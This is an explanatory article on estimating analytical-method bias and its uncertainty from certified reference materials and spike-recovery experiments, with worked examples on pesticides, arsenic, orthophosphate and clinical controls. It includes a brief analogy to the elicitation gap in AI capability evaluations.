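# Estimating the size and uncertainty of a bias from reference materials and recovery studies

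## What a bias is and what is needed to measure one

In analytical chemistry, the bias of a method is the part of its error that stays the same, or keeps the same average, when the laboratory repeats the measurement. For example, an instrument usually cannot measure a pesticide inside an orange or a grain of wheat, so the analyst first transfers the pesticide into a simpler solution and measures that. Thompson, Ellison and colleagues (1999), in *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement*, report that this transfer often leaves a substantial part of the pesticide behind. The result for the food will then be too low each time, even if the instrument measures the solution perfectly. To see how milling affects the share of pesticide extracted, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Affecting Incurred Pesticide Extraction in Cereals*, soaked rice,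 wheat, barley and oats in nine pesticides, then dried and milled the grain.

Suppose an orange contains 1.00 mg/kg of the pesticide thiabendazole and the extraction releases 70% of it. Ten careful repeat measurements might run from 0.67 to 0.73 mg/kg, with a mean near 0.70. An analyst with only these results could not tell that the true value is 1.00. More repeats would reduce the scatter of the mean but not this error. The mean of n repeats scatters less than a single result by a factor of √n, so the mean of a hundred repeats would scatter a tenth as much as a single result but would still be about 30% too low.

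*Handbook of Internal Quality Control* (Magnusson, Hovind and colleagues, 2026) lists sixty results that a laboratory obtained for a solution containing 60.0 µg/L of zinc. The results range from 54.4 to 66.3, with a mean of 60.3 and a standard deviation of 2.6. Because the analysts know the true concentration, they can see that the method has no detectable bias. The mean differs from it by 0.3, which is no more than chance would produce in a mean of sixty such results. If the method lost 30% of the zinc, so that every result were multiplied by 0.7, the mean would fall to 42.2, but the standard deviation would still be 4.3% of the mean. An analyst who did not know the true concentration could not tell from the relative scatter which series was biased.

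### The terms

The analyte is the substance the laboratory is looking for, and the matrix is everything else in the sample. The measurand is the fully specified quantity the laboratory intends to measure. For example, if the analyte is thiabendazole, the measurand could be the mass of thiabendazole per kilogram of a particular batch of whole oranges.

The error of a result is its difference from the true value of the measurand, which nobody knows exactly. A laboratory can, however, obtain a reference value, which is an independently established value with a stated uncertainty. The bias is the mean of the laboratory's results minus the reference value, and dividing it by the reference value gives the relative bias. (*Water quality*, a 2012 ISO standard on measurement uncertainty, uses slightly stricter terms, calling the constant part of the error the "systematic error" and an estimate of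 it the "bias".) Chemists often express the same information as a recovery, R, the amount found divided by the amount known to be present or added. The relative bias is R − 1, so the orange method, with R = 0.70, has a relative bias of −30%.

*Estimation of measurement uncertainty in chemical analysis* (Leito, Jalukse and Helm, 2020), a course text from the University of Tartu, stresses that an uncertainty, unlike an error, has no sign. It is the half-width of an interval around the result in which the true value lies with some probability, so a laboratory cannot use it to correct the result. The standard uncertainty, u, expresses it as a standard deviation. Multiplying u by a coverage factor, usually 2 for a probability of about 95%, gives the expanded uncertainty, U. For example, a reported result of (0.156 ± 0.012) mg/L with a coverage factor of 2 means that the standard uncertainty is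 0.006 mg/L and that the true value very probably lies between 0.144 and 0.168 mg/L.

That statement is only as reliable as the laboratory's knowledge of its bias. If the orange laboratory based its uncertainty on scatter alone, it might report 0.70 ± 0.04 mg/kg, an interval well below 1.00 mg/kg.

### Where a reference value can come from

Thompson and colleagues describe the ideal way to measure a bias as a thought experiment. A laboratory has a definitive method that loses none of the analyte but is too expensive for everyday use. It applies both this method and its routine method to a large set of typical samples that covers every matrix and concentration of interest. The ratio of the two results gives the routine method's recovery, with its uncertainty, for any sample the laboratory will meet.

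Such a method seldom exists, so laboratories use substitutes. *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty from in-house precision and recovery data* (Bettencourt da Silva, 2026) lists four: certified reference materials, which have a certified value and its uncertainty; materials left over from proficiency tests, in which many laboratories measure the same thing; samples characterised by another method; and samples to which the laboratory has added a known amount of analyte. All of them should resemble the real samples in their matrix, in the chemical form of the analyte and, where it matters, in how firmly the analyte binds to the matrix. The last condition is the hard one to meet for pesticides. If a reference item releases its analyte more easily than real food does, it will overstate the recovery from real food.

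Even with a sound reference value, a small bias is hard to establish. Magnusson and colleagues write that it is often difficult to tell whether a small difference comes from random or systematic error. The zinc series is an example, since its results are compatible with both no bias and a bias of half a percent.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

A laboratory that wants one uncertainty for its results has to combine what it knows about scatter with what it knows about bias. Magnusson and colleagues arrange the sources of error as a ladder with four steps: the bias of the method as such, the bias that a particular laboratory adds by the way it carries the method out, the variation from day to day, and the scatter between repeats made within a short time. The handbook of Nordtest, a Nordic body that publishes guidance for testing laboratories, reduces the four steps to two components:

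u_c = √(u(Rw)² + u(bias)²)

Here u_c is the combined standard uncertainty. The term u(Rw) is the within-laboratory reproducibility, the spread of one laboratory's results over months as the day, operator and reagents change. It includes both day-to-day variation and short-term scatter. The term u(bias) covers the method's bias and the laboratory's own. The laboratory computes it from its results' deviations from reference values and the uncertainty of those values.

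If u(Rw) is 4% of the result and u(bias) is 3%, the combined standard uncertainty is 5% and the expanded uncertainty is 10%. Because the components add as squares, the larger one contributes most of the combined uncertainty. Halving the scatter to 2% would still leave a combined uncertainty of 3.6%, and further repetition could not reduce it below the 3% that comes from the bias.

Whether an effect counts as bias or as random scatter depends on the period that the data cover. The University of Tartu course explains this with titration, in which the analyst adds a solution of known strength, the titrant, until a reaction is complete, and calculates the amount of analyte from the volume used. Suppose the laboratory makes fresh titrant every week, and this week's batch is 1% weaker than its label. Every result this week will be about 1% too high, and repeating the measurement within the week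 will not reveal the error. Next week's batch will be off by some other amount, perhaps in the other direction. Over a year the laboratory uses some fifty batches, so the error that is fixed within each week becomes part of the scatter. Similarly, the error from an instrument's daily calibration is constant within a day but varies randomly over a year. The Nordtest approach therefore calls for data from several months, preferably a year. Ten repeats on one afternoon would leave all these effects out of u(Rw), and they would not have been included in u(bias) either.

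The number of results matters as well as the period. ISO's *Water quality* (2025), which revises the 2012 standard, raised the minimum number of measurements for estimating within-laboratory reproducibility from eight to twenty, except for a first estimate.

A fixed error becomes random over time only if its cause changes. Bettencourt da Silva gives the example of the stock solution used to prepare calibration standards. If a laboratory used a single lot throughout its validation study, any error in that lot affects all the data in the same way, and routine work with later lots needs an extra uncertainty component. This component is usually negligible, though the laboratory should check. In some fields, such as pharmaceutical monitoring, laboratories validate a method and use it on the same day, so they need the scatter and mean recovery for that day rather than for a whole year.

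Incomplete extraction does not average out in this way. A solvent that leaves 30% of the pesticide in the food in January will still do so in July, even with a different analyst. The loss stays in the bias term however long the laboratory collects data, and only a comparison with a reference value will reveal it.

### Total amounts and amounts that a procedure defines

So far the measurand has been the total amount of analyte in the sample, but often it is something else. A customer who asks about chromium in industrial waste may want to know the total chromium, the chromium that aqua regia (a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acids) extracts under fixed conditions, or only what water extracts in a standard test. The amounts extractable by acid or water are operationally defined measurands, which means they are defined by the procedure used to measure them. Thompson and colleagues call a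 method for such a quantity "empirical" and a method meant to measure the total "rational".

Whether there is a bias to measure depends on how the measurand is defined. Suppose a waste sample contains 100 mg/kg of chromium, of which aqua regia dissolves 60 mg/kg. A result of 60 mg/kg is 40% too low for total chromium but correct for chromium extractable with aqua regia, because that measurand excludes the chromium left in the solid. Thompson and colleagues therefore set the recovery of an empirical method at 1 and its uncertainty at zero. Any variation between repeats already appears in the scatter of the results.

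Laboratories do sometimes measure recovery for such methods. In the standard test for certain aromatic amines in leather, the laboratory adds known amounts and should find more than 70% of the benzidine and more than 20% of another compound. Bettencourt da Silva explains that these thresholds are used to check that the laboratory is carrying out the procedure properly. The laboratory does not use the recovery to calculate the result or its uncertainty.

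A result can still be biased when the quantity being measured is defined operationally. The standard for lead extractable with aqua regia specifies the extraction but often lets the laboratory choose how to measure lead in the finished extract, and a badly calibrated instrument will give a wrong value. The laboratory can test this step separately by adding a known amount of lead to the finished extract. A laboratory also cannot dismiss a loss of analyte just by declaring its method empirical, because results from different laboratories are then comparable only if they all follow the same protocol, and Thompson and colleagues point out that in many fields the methods change too fast for that. If part of a residue is known to be impossible to extract with the method, they want the certificate to state that the result covers only the "available" analyte.

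### The guidance, and the habit of not correcting

This guidance goes back to the 1993 *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which calls for an equation containing every influence on the result. Chemists found such an equation hard to write. Bettencourt da Silva gives the example of a tomato's ripeness, which affects the measurement of some pesticides in a way that is difficult to model. Later documents therefore start from data that laboratories already have. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) published its guidelines on recovery in 1999. Nordtest published its handbook, TR 537, in 2003 and the fourth edition in 2017. ISO 11352, a standard for water laboratories that builds on the Nordtest handbook, was published in 2012, with a second edition in 2025. Eurachem and CITAC, two international groups of analytical chemists, issued the third edition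 of their general guide, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Analytical Measurement* (Ellison and Williams, 2012). In 2026 they added the guide on precision and recovery data, for cases where the simpler documents do not give accurate enough values or small enough uncertainties.

A laboratory that knows its recovery could correct a result by dividing by it, so the orange result of 0.70 mg/kg becomes 0.70 / 0.70 = 1.00 mg/kg. Thompson and colleagues recommended this correction unless there is a specific reason against it. AOAC International, an association that publishes official methods of analysis, accepted their scientific principles but rejected correction as a general policy. There are good reasons to hesitate, because the recovery may differ from one food to the next, the estimate may rest on added pesticide that comes out more easily than the pesticide already in the food, and some legal limits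 are based on uncorrected results. But with a limit of 1.0 mg/kg and a recovery of 0.70, a raw result of 0.80 mg/kg passes until correction raises it to 1.14 mg/kg, which is over the limit. In official pesticide control, the European Union accepts methods with a mean recovery between 70% and 120%, so two approved laboratories could report uncorrected results of 0.70 and 1.20 mg/kg for the same orange.

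Laboratories often leave the bias in the result and enlarge the uncertainty instead, as the Nordtest handbook and ISO 11352 allow. The reported result then does not show that the method gives low results, because an uncertainty has no sign. The laboratory still has to estimate the bias, because if it cannot tell a loss of 5% from one of 30%, it does not know how much uncertainty to add.

Tests of what AI models can do have a comparable problem. The evaluator gives a model a set of tasks with a certain prompt, tools, computing budget and scaffold, which is the software around the model that supplies tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the model's best performance by improving these things or by training the model further on the same kind of task. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability the evaluation measured and the greater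 capability that better elicitation would have shown. The bias is mostly towards too low a score, although a model can also score too high, for instance when the test questions were in its training data. If a model solves 30% of the tasks, repeating the same test narrows the error bar around 30% but doesn't show how the model would have done with another scaffold. The 30% may be correct as an operationally defined result, the success rate with this prompt, these tools and this budget, but it is biased when read as the most that the model can do.

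## Certified reference materials

The producer of a certified reference material (CRM) prepares a uniform batch of a material such as dried sediment or powdered food, establishes how much of the analyte it contains, and sells it in small portions with a certificate. A laboratory can analyse the material as if it were an ordinary sample and compare the mean of its results with the certified value.

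### Choosing and measuring a material

The material needs a matrix and concentration close to those of the routine samples. Its certified value also needs a small uncertainty, because a laboratory cannot know its bias more precisely than it knows that value. Bettencourt da Silva advises that this uncertainty should typically be less than a third or a fifth of the largest uncertainty acceptable for the purpose.

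An example in the same guide shows that this is not always possible. A laboratory measures arsenic in river and marine sediments to assign dredged material to one of five contamination classes under Portuguese law. The second class runs from 20 to 50 mg/kg, and the guide uses this width to derive a maximum acceptable expanded uncertainty of 3.75 mg/kg. The CRM, a sediment from Lake Ontario, has a certified value of (23.00 ± 1.84) mg/kg, so its expanded uncertainty alone is about half the maximum allowed for the final result.

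The laboratory takes the CRM through the same steps as a sample. For arsenic, the analyst weighs out about 0.5 g (the certified value holds only for portions of at least 0.2 g), dissolves it in strong acids in a closed vessel heated by microwaves, dilutes the solution and measures the arsenic with a spectrometer. The University of Tartu course calls it critical to include sample preparation, because an analyst who put a certified arsenic solution straight into the spectrometer could detect a calibration error but not a loss during digestion. However, the analyst cannot use a CRM that arrives as a dry powder to detect losses from the sieving, freeze-drying and milling that real sediment goes through before weighing.

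The laboratory also has to spread the analyses over time, so that one day's calibration error does not look like a lasting bias. Koch (2010), in *Measurement Uncertainty*, and Magnusson, Näykki and colleagues (2008), in *Håndbok for beregning av måleusikkerhet ved miljølaboratorier*, the Norwegian edition of the Nordtest handbook, ask for at least five separate analytical series. Magnusson and colleagues suggest five different days. The arsenic laboratory analysed its CRM ten times on ten days.

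### One material

For a single CRM, the Nordtest formula is

u(bias) = √(bias² + s²/n + u(Cref)²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the laboratory's n results and u(Cref) is the standard uncertainty of the certified value. Laboratories usually enter the bias, s and u(Cref) as percentages. The formula includes the bias because the laboratory will not correct its results for it. The other two terms cover the error in the estimated bias, which comes from the scatter of the laboratory's mean and from the certified value.

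In Koch's example, a reference material has a certified value of 11.5 ± 0.5 at 95% confidence. A laboratory analyses it twelve times and finds a mean of 11.9 with a standard deviation of 2.2%.

- The bias is (11.9 − 11.5) / 11.5 = 3.48%.
- The scatter of the mean is 2.2% / √12 = 0.64%.
- The half-width of 0.5 divided by 1.96, the exact coverage factor for 95%, is 0.26, so u(Cref) is 2.21% of the certified value.

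The result is u(bias) = √(3.48² + 0.64² + 2.21²) = 4.2%. The bias accounts for about 70% of the sum under the root, and the uncertainty of the certified value accounts for most of the rest. If the mean stayed the same, analysing the material a thousand times instead of twelve would lower the result only to 4.1%.

The uncertainty of a certified value can determine whether a method meets its uncertainty requirement. Magnusson and colleagues describe a laboratory that measures polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) in sediment and uses a CRM as its regular control sample. The laboratory estimates both the within-laboratory reproducibility, u(Rw), and the bias from the same 22 results. Their mean is 144 µg/kg, 5.3% below the certified value of 152 ± 14 µg/kg, and their relative standard deviation is 8%, so u(Rw) is 8%. Including the standard uncertainty of the certified value, u(Cref) = 4.7%, gives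 a u(bias) of 7.3%. Combining u(bias) with u(Rw) gives an expanded uncertainty of 22%, above the required maximum of 20%. If the certified value had no uncertainty, the same measurements would have given 19.5%.

### Several materials

A single CRM gives the bias for one matrix at one concentration, and the bias generally changes with both. A laboratory with several CRMs finds a bias for each and combines them as a root mean square:

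RMSbias = √((bias₁² + bias₂² + … + bias_N²) / N)

u(bias) = √(RMSbias² + u(Cref)²)

Here u(Cref) is the average standard uncertainty of the certified values. In Koch's example, the biases for three CRMs are 3.48%, −0.9% and 2.4%, which have a root mean square of 2.5%. The average u(Cref) is 1.9%, so u(bias) is √(2.5² + 1.9²), or about 3.1%.

The term s²/n is no longer needed, because the scatter of each mean is already part of the bias found for that material. The drawback, as Leito (2013) points out in *Uncertainty estimation approach based on validation and Quality Control Data*, is that with too few bias estimates, u(bias) contains a large share of random error and may be too high. For example, a laboratory with no bias whose means scatter by 2% would typically find an RMSbias of about 2%.

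A second drawback is that squaring removes the sign. Suppose one laboratory finds −3% for each of four materials, while another finds +3%, −3%, +3% and −3%. Both have an RMSbias of 3%. The first laboratory consistently loses 3% of the analyte and could remove nearly all of the error by dividing its results by 0.97. The second has an average bias of zero, so no single correction would help, and it does not know whether its next result will be too high or too low.

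An exercise from the University of Tartu has data of the first kind. A laboratory measures protein in two CRMs, ham with 19.6 g per 100 g and cheese with 26.3 g per 100 g, and determines the bias twice for each. It finds 20.1 and 20.4 for the ham and 26.9 and 27.2 for the cheese. All four results are too high, by 0.70 g per 100 g on average, and each bias is within 0.2 of that average. The formula gives u(bias) = 0.79 g per 100 g. It would give the same value if one ham result and one cheese result had been too low by the same amounts. A laboratory that keeps only u(bias) therefore loses its most useful finding, that its method gives high results for both foods.

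### Testing whether the recovery differs from 1

The 2026 guide edited by Bettencourt da Silva keeps the size of the bias apart from the uncertainty about it. The laboratory calculates the recovery for each material, R = c/C, where c is its mean result and C the reference value. The standard uncertainty of that recovery is

u_R = R × √((s/(c√n))² + (u(C)/C)²)

With N materials, the laboratory averages the recoveries. To calculate the uncertainty of the average, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared individual uncertainties and divides the result by N. Neither expression includes the bias.

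The guide's example is orthophosphate in fresh water, measured in two CRMs and one sample left over from a proficiency test. All concentrations are in mg/L.

| Material | Reference value | Mean found | Analyses | R | u_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First CRM | 2.24 ± 0.10 | 2.31 | 12 | 1.031 | 0.027 |
| Second CRM | 1.000 ± 0.050 | 1.032 | 10 | 1.032 | 0.038 |
| Proficiency test sample | 1.77 ± 0.23 | 1.70 | 1 | 0.960 | 0.101 |

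The mean recovery is 1.008 and its standard uncertainty is √(0.027² + 0.038² + 0.101²) / 3 = 0.037. The proficiency test sample, which the laboratory analysed only once, contributes more than 80% of the sum under the root. Without it, the mean recovery would be 1.032 and its standard uncertainty 0.023. Bettencourt da Silva notes that a laboratory can give the more certain recoveries more weight when their uncertainties differ this much.

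The laboratory then tests whether the mean recovery differs significantly from 1, using a test that Thompson and colleagues described in 1999. It divides the distance of the mean recovery from 1 by its uncertainty, |1 − R| / u_R, and compares the ratio with a critical value from Student's t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation calculated from few measurements. At 95% confidence the critical value is about 2 for more than ten recovery tests, and larger for fewer. If the ratio is above the critical value, the difference is significant and the laboratory has to correct its results or deal with the bias in some other way. For orthophosphate the ratio is 0.008 / 0.037 = 0.2, so the laboratory can treat the recovery as 1.

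The laboratory still has to include u_R in the uncertainty of its results. Thompson and colleagues explain that an experiment with this outcome could not have distinguished the true recovery from any other value within about 2u_R of 1. For orthophosphate, that range is 0.93 to 1.07.

The arsenic laboratory's ten results for the Lake Ontario sediment had a mean of 21.04 mg/kg against the certified 23.00 mg/kg, so the recovery was 0.915, with a standard uncertainty of 0.038. The recovery differs from 1 by 2.24 standard uncertainties, just below the critical value of 2.26 for ten results. The guide therefore treats the apparent loss of 8.5% as compatible with no loss. If the laboratory had obtained the same mean and scatter from twenty analyses, the difference would have been 2.28 standard uncertainties, above the critical value of 2.09, and the loss would have been significant.

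The table below shows both routes applied to the three single-CRM cases described so far and to a fourth from Magnusson and colleagues, the biochemical oxygen demand of waste water (the oxygen that microorganisms use up in breaking down the waste).

| Case | Bias | u(Cref) | u(bias), Nordtest | u_R, 2026 guide | Ratio | Critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koch's example | +3.5% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 1.5 | 2.20 |
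| Oxygen demand | +4.3% | 1.2% | 4.5% | 1.4% | 3.0 | 2.10 |
| PCBs | −5.3% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 4.7% | 1.1 | 2.08 |
| Arsenic | −8.5% | 4.0% | 9.5% | 3.8% | 2.2 | 2.26 |

The PCB and arsenic biases are larger than the oxygen demand bias, but only the oxygen demand bias is significant, because its reference value is three to four times as precise as theirs. A laboratory passes this test more easily if the reference value is poorly known or its own results scatter widely. With very many results and a precise reference value, even a trivial bias becomes significant. Bettencourt da Silva allows the laboratory to ignore such a bias if it is negligible next to the total uncertainty.

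The choice of route makes a practical difference for arsenic. With a within-laboratory reproducibility of 4.5%, a reading of 16.0 mg/kg has an expanded uncertainty of 1.9 mg/kg by the guide's route and 3.4 mg/kg by the Nordtest formula. If the method does lose 8.5% of the arsenic, the true value behind this reading is 17.5 mg/kg. That is inside both intervals, but close to the upper end of the narrower one (14.1 to 17.9 mg/kg).

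Many regulations accept any recovery within stated limits, and the guide describes three ways of applying them. For example, suppose the limits are 90% and 110% and the recovery has a standard uncertainty of 2.4%. Under simple acceptance, the measured recovery only has to lie between the limits. Under stringent acceptance, the laboratory has to show with 95% confidence that the true recovery is within them, so the measured value must lie between about 94% and 106%. Relaxed acceptance rejects a method only if its recovery is demonstrably outside the limits, so it allows measured values from about 86% to 114%. A measured recovery of 92% would pass under simple and relaxed acceptance but fail under stringent acceptance.

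The stringent version suits a user who needs assurance that a method loses little, because imprecise data are less likely to pass it. The arsenic data passed the ordinary significance test but would fail this one by a wide margin. They do not show with 95% confidence that the recovery is even above 85%.

### When materials disagree

An average recovery is useful only if the materials have roughly the same recovery. To compare two materials, the laboratory divides the difference between their recoveries by its standard uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²), and regards the recoveries as equivalent if the ratio is no more than about 2. With more materials there are more pairs to compare, and a greater chance of finding at least one difference that is not real. For three comparisons at 95% confidence, that chance can be as high as 14%.

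A chi-squared test avoids this by comparing all the recoveries at once. The laboratory first calculates a weighted mean, in which each recovery has the weight 1/u². It then divides each recovery's distance from this mean by that recovery's uncertainty, squares the ratios and adds them up:

χ² = Σ ((R_k − R_mean) / u_k)²

If the recoveries differ only by measurement error, the sum should be close to N − 1. If the sum exceeds a critical value, which is 6.0 for three materials and 32.7 for twenty-two, the laboratory concludes that the recoveries differ by more than measurement error.

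The guide continues the arsenic example with two more sets of reference items. In the first, the laboratory supplements the CRM with two of its own sediments, analysing each before and after adding a known amount of arsenic. The recoveries are 0.915 for the CRM and 0.901 and 1.034 for the two sediments. The last has a standard uncertainty of 0.082, and the differences are not significant. All three pairwise comparisons give ratios of 1.5 or less, and the chi-squared sum, about 2.3, is also well below its critical value. In the second set, the laboratory uses 22 sediments from proficiency tests, analysing each once. Their recoveries range from 0.83 to 1.02 and the chi-squared sum is 8.8, so again there is no significant disagreement.

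When the test finds a difference, the cleanest remedy is to split the scope of the method and use a separate recovery for each group of matrices. For example, the guide mentions that sodium chloride interferes with the measurement of copper in marine sediment, so a laboratory should distinguish marine from river sediment. The European Commission's (2017) guidance on dioxins and PCBs has sections on grouping matrices and on estimating u(bias) from a CRM with a representative matrix.

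Splitting is not always practical, because a laboratory may receive too many kinds of sample or may not know in advance which kind it has. It can then add the standard deviation of the recoveries, s(R), as a further uncertainty term:

u = √(u_R² + s(R)²)

A laboratory may also add this term to avoid testing for differences. The choice has a large effect in the arsenic example.

| Reference items | Mean recovery | Uncertainty without s(R) | Uncertainty with s(R) |
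|---|---|---|---|
| One CRM | 0.915 | 0.038 | – |
| One CRM and two sediments with added arsenic | 0.950 | 0.032 | 0.080 |
| 22 proficiency test sediments | 0.917 | 0.016 | 0.049 |

With three reference items, including s(R) more than doubles the uncertainty of the recovery. It also raises the coverage factor from 2 to 4.3, because a standard deviation from three values is unreliable. For a sediment with 16 mg/kg of arsenic, the expanded uncertainty rises from 1.8 to 6.3 mg/kg, above the permitted 3.75 mg/kg, and the method is then fit for purpose only below 9.5 mg/kg. The guide omits s(R) on the grounds that the three recoveries are statistically equivalent. This argument is weak because one recovery is so uncertain that the test would have missed a 10% difference between the two sediments.

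If s(R) is left out of the uncertainty, the mean recovery of 0.917 for the 22 sediments is 5.2 standard uncertainties below 1, so the loss is significant and the laboratory has to correct for it. If s(R) is included, the mean is only 1.7 standard uncertainties below 1 and no correction is necessary. The guide allows either, but 21 of the 22 recoveries are below 1, which would be very unlikely if the method lost nothing. s(R) describes how far the recovery of the next sediment may lie from the average, so it belongs in the uncertainty of a result for that sediment. It has little bearing on whether the average is below 1, because the average over 22 sediments is known much more precisely than the recovery of any one of them.

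The chi-squared sum for the 22 sediments is 8.8, well below the normal value of about 21. This suggests that the individual uncertainties, which are between 6% and 8%, are too large. The laboratory derived them mainly from the 7.3% scatter of an arsenic solution measured on thirty days, but the sediment recoveries scatter by only 4.6%. With uncertainties this large, the test would not detect moderate differences between sediments.

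Thompson and colleagues give more weight to how recovery varies between matrices. They recommend a minimum of probably ten diverse matrices and take the standard deviation of recovery across them as the main part of its uncertainty. Even for a narrow category such as bovine liver, they want specimens that differ in sex, age, breed and storage time. If cooking or processing a food is likely to affect recovery, the set should include examples from different stages.

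The statistics support using about this many materials. If recoveries follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation calculated from three materials can be too small by a factor of six at 95% confidence, compared with a factor of 1.8 for ten materials. Thompson and colleagues also observe that reference materials are scarce, so few laboratories could meet the recommendation with CRMs alone. The arsenic laboratory reached 22 materials only by using proficiency test samples.

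### Materials that behave differently from real samples

All these calculations assume that routine samples have the same recovery as the reference materials. Thompson and colleagues use the term "matrix mismatch" for cases where a laboratory estimates the recovery for one matrix and applies it to another. The arsenic example may be such a case, since the CRM comes from a freshwater lake and the method is for river and marine sediments. The guide states that using a single CRM means assuming that the method performs equally well on the CRM and on the unknown samples.

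The problem is worse for food. A producer has to dry a food and grind it to a fine powder to keep it stable and uniform, and Thompson and colleagues expect this to change the recovery compared with fresh food of the same kind. They do not say in which direction, but the powder could plausibly release the analyte more readily, because grinding breaks up the tissue and exposes more surface to the solvent.

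Suppose the orange laboratory, whose method extracts 70% of the thiabendazole from fresh fruit, tests the method on a powdered orange CRM and recovers 95%. It would conclude that the method loses 5%. A fresh orange containing 1.00 mg/kg would still give a result of 0.70 mg/kg, and correcting for the recovery from the powder would raise this only to 0.74 mg/kg. The laboratory would not detect the error by running more replicates, using a CRM with a better certificate, or testing ten more powdered CRMs.

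A difference in concentration can have a similar effect. Surfaces in the sample or on the glassware may irreversibly bind a limited amount of the analyte. If they hold 0.1 µg, a sample containing 10 µg loses 1% and a sample containing 0.2 µg loses half. A CRM with a high concentration would then show almost no loss. Thompson and colleagues recommend studying a range of concentrations or, if resources are too limited, the most important concentration, such as a legal limit.

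Clinical chemists have a related term, commutability. A reference material is commutable if the results of different measurement methods relate to each other in the same way for the material as for real patient samples. Manufacturers often freeze-dry control materials or add preservatives, and a reagent may then react differently with them than with fresh serum. Suppose two instruments both measure patients' blood correctly, but on a freeze-dried control the first reads the certified value and the second reads 8% below it. A laboratory with the second instrument would find a bias of −8%. If it divided its results by 0.92 to correct for this, every patient's result would become about 9% too high.

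Organisers of quality assessment schemes for clinical laboratories try to limit this problem. According to *Estimation of bias using EQA materials* (Kallner, 2018), they distribute samples that are "as commutable as possible with patient material" and report the results in groups of laboratories with similar or identical measuring systems. If the material causes two systems to give different results, grouping prevents that difference from being counted as one laboratory's bias. However, it also hides any bias that all users of a system share.

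A laboratory can check commutability without knowing any true values. It measures a set of real samples and the reference material with two methods, then checks whether the results from the two methods are related in the same way for the material as for the samples. The orange laboratory could compare its usual extraction with a harsher one. If the usual method gave 95% of the harsher method's result for the powder but only 70% for fresh fruit, the powder would be unsuitable, however good its certificate, for estimating the bias on fresh fruit.

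## Recovery of a known addition

A laboratory without a suitable CRM can make its own reference by adding a known amount of the analyte, called a spike, to a real sample. The analyst measures one portion of the sample as it is and another after the addition. The recovery is the difference between the two results divided by the amount added. For example, if a water sample measures 40 µg/L before the addition of 20 µg/L and 58 µg/L afterwards, the difference is 18 µg/L and the recovery is 90%.

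The experiment is cheap and needs only the pure substance. It uses the sample's own matrix, which avoids the drying and grinding that can make a CRM behave differently from fresh food. If the laboratory has a sample of the same matrix without the analyte (a matrix blank), it can spike that instead. The calculation is then the same as for a CRM, with the amount added as the reference value. Most samples, though, contain some native analyte, which the analyst has to subtract.

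### The formula and its uncertainty

Bettencourt da Silva gives the recovery for one spiked sample as

R = (c₁ − c₀) / c₊

Here c₀ is the mean result before spiking, c₁ the mean result after spiking and c₊ the concentration added. The standard uncertainty of R is

u_R = R × √((s₁²/n + s₀²/m) / (c₁ − c₀)² + (u(c₊)/c₊)²)

The terms s₁²/n and s₀²/m are the variances of the two means, from n analyses after spiking and m before. Both are included because an error in either mean causes an equal error in the difference. The last term is the relative uncertainty of the amount added. When a laboratory spikes several samples, it averages the recoveries and combines their uncertainties as it does for several CRMs.

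Laboratories usually measure both portions in the same run, so s₁ and s₀ are short-term standard deviations. Some errors in that day's calibration therefore do not appear in the recovery. If these errors might matter, the guide advises measuring the two portions on different days or adding a separate uncertainty component.

The guide's example is orthophosphate in two samples of river water, with concentrations in µg/L.

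| | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean before spiking | 35.21 | 55.14 |
| Standard deviation, number of analyses | 1.054, 16 | 1.802, 1 |
| Mean after spiking | 66.30 | 64.02 |
| Standard deviation, number of analyses | 1.405, 16 | 1.934, 5 |
| Amount added | 30.00 ± 0.10 | 10.000 ± 0.040 |
| Recovery | 1.036 | 0.888 |
| Standard uncertainty of the recovery | 0.015 | 0.200 |

The figures after ± in this table are standard uncertainties. The mean recovery is 96.2%, and its standard uncertainty is √(0.015² + 0.200²) / 2, or 10%. Sample B contributes more than 99% of the sum under the square root. With sample A alone, the standard uncertainty would be 1.5%.

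Sample B is so uninformative because the analyst added only 10 µg/L to a sample that already contained about 55 µg/L. The difference of 8.88 µg/L between the results before and after spiking has a standard uncertainty of 2.0 µg/L, which is small relative to 55 µg/L but is a fifth of the amount added. Analysing the unspiked sample five times instead of once would have reduced the uncertainty of the recovery from 20% to about 12%, whereas a spike of 55 µg/L would have reduced it to about 4% without any extra analyses.

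Including sample B also changes the conclusion. The unweighted mean of 96.2% is well within one standard uncertainty of 100%, so the laboratory would find no sign of bias. But the recovery for sample A alone is 2.4 standard uncertainties above 100%, which is just significant by the test used for CRMs and suggests that the method gives results that are 3.6% too high. The unweighted mean obscures this because it counts the poor experiment as much as the good one. If the laboratory weighted each recovery by 1/u², the mean would be 103.5% and its standard uncertainty would still be 1.5%.

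### How much to add

The effect of the spike's size on the uncertainty of the recovery follows from the formula. Suppose the analyst measures each portion once, each measurement scatters by 3% of its value, and the method recovers all of a spike whose amount is known exactly. If the spike is k times the native amount, the uncertainty of the recovery is 3% × √((1 + k)² + 1) / k.

| Spike as a multiple of the native amount | Standard uncertainty of the recovery |
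|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from raising the spike to the level of the native analyte, and raising it beyond twice that level adds little. Thompson and colleagues likewise advise that the spike should be at least as large as the native amount if that amount is appreciable. The 2026 guide says only that the spike should be large enough to distinguish from the native concentration. A very large spike, however, tests the method at a concentration that the laboratory may seldom meet.

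The volume of the spike should be small. Thorburn Burns, Danzer and Townshend (2002), in *Use of the terms "recovery" and "apparent recovery" in analytical procedures*, recommend a concentrated spiking solution so that the addition hardly dilutes the matrix. Suppose an analyst adds 10 mL of spiking solution to 100 mL of water containing 50 µg/L of analyte, and the spike contributes 50 µg/L to the mixture. The extra volume dilutes the native analyte to 45.5 µg/L, so a perfect method would give 95.5 µg/L. Subtracting the original 50 µg/L then gives an apparent recovery of 91%, although no analyte was lost. The analyst can correct for the dilution of the analyte by calculation, but not for the dilution of matrix components that interfere with the measurement.

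### Several matrices

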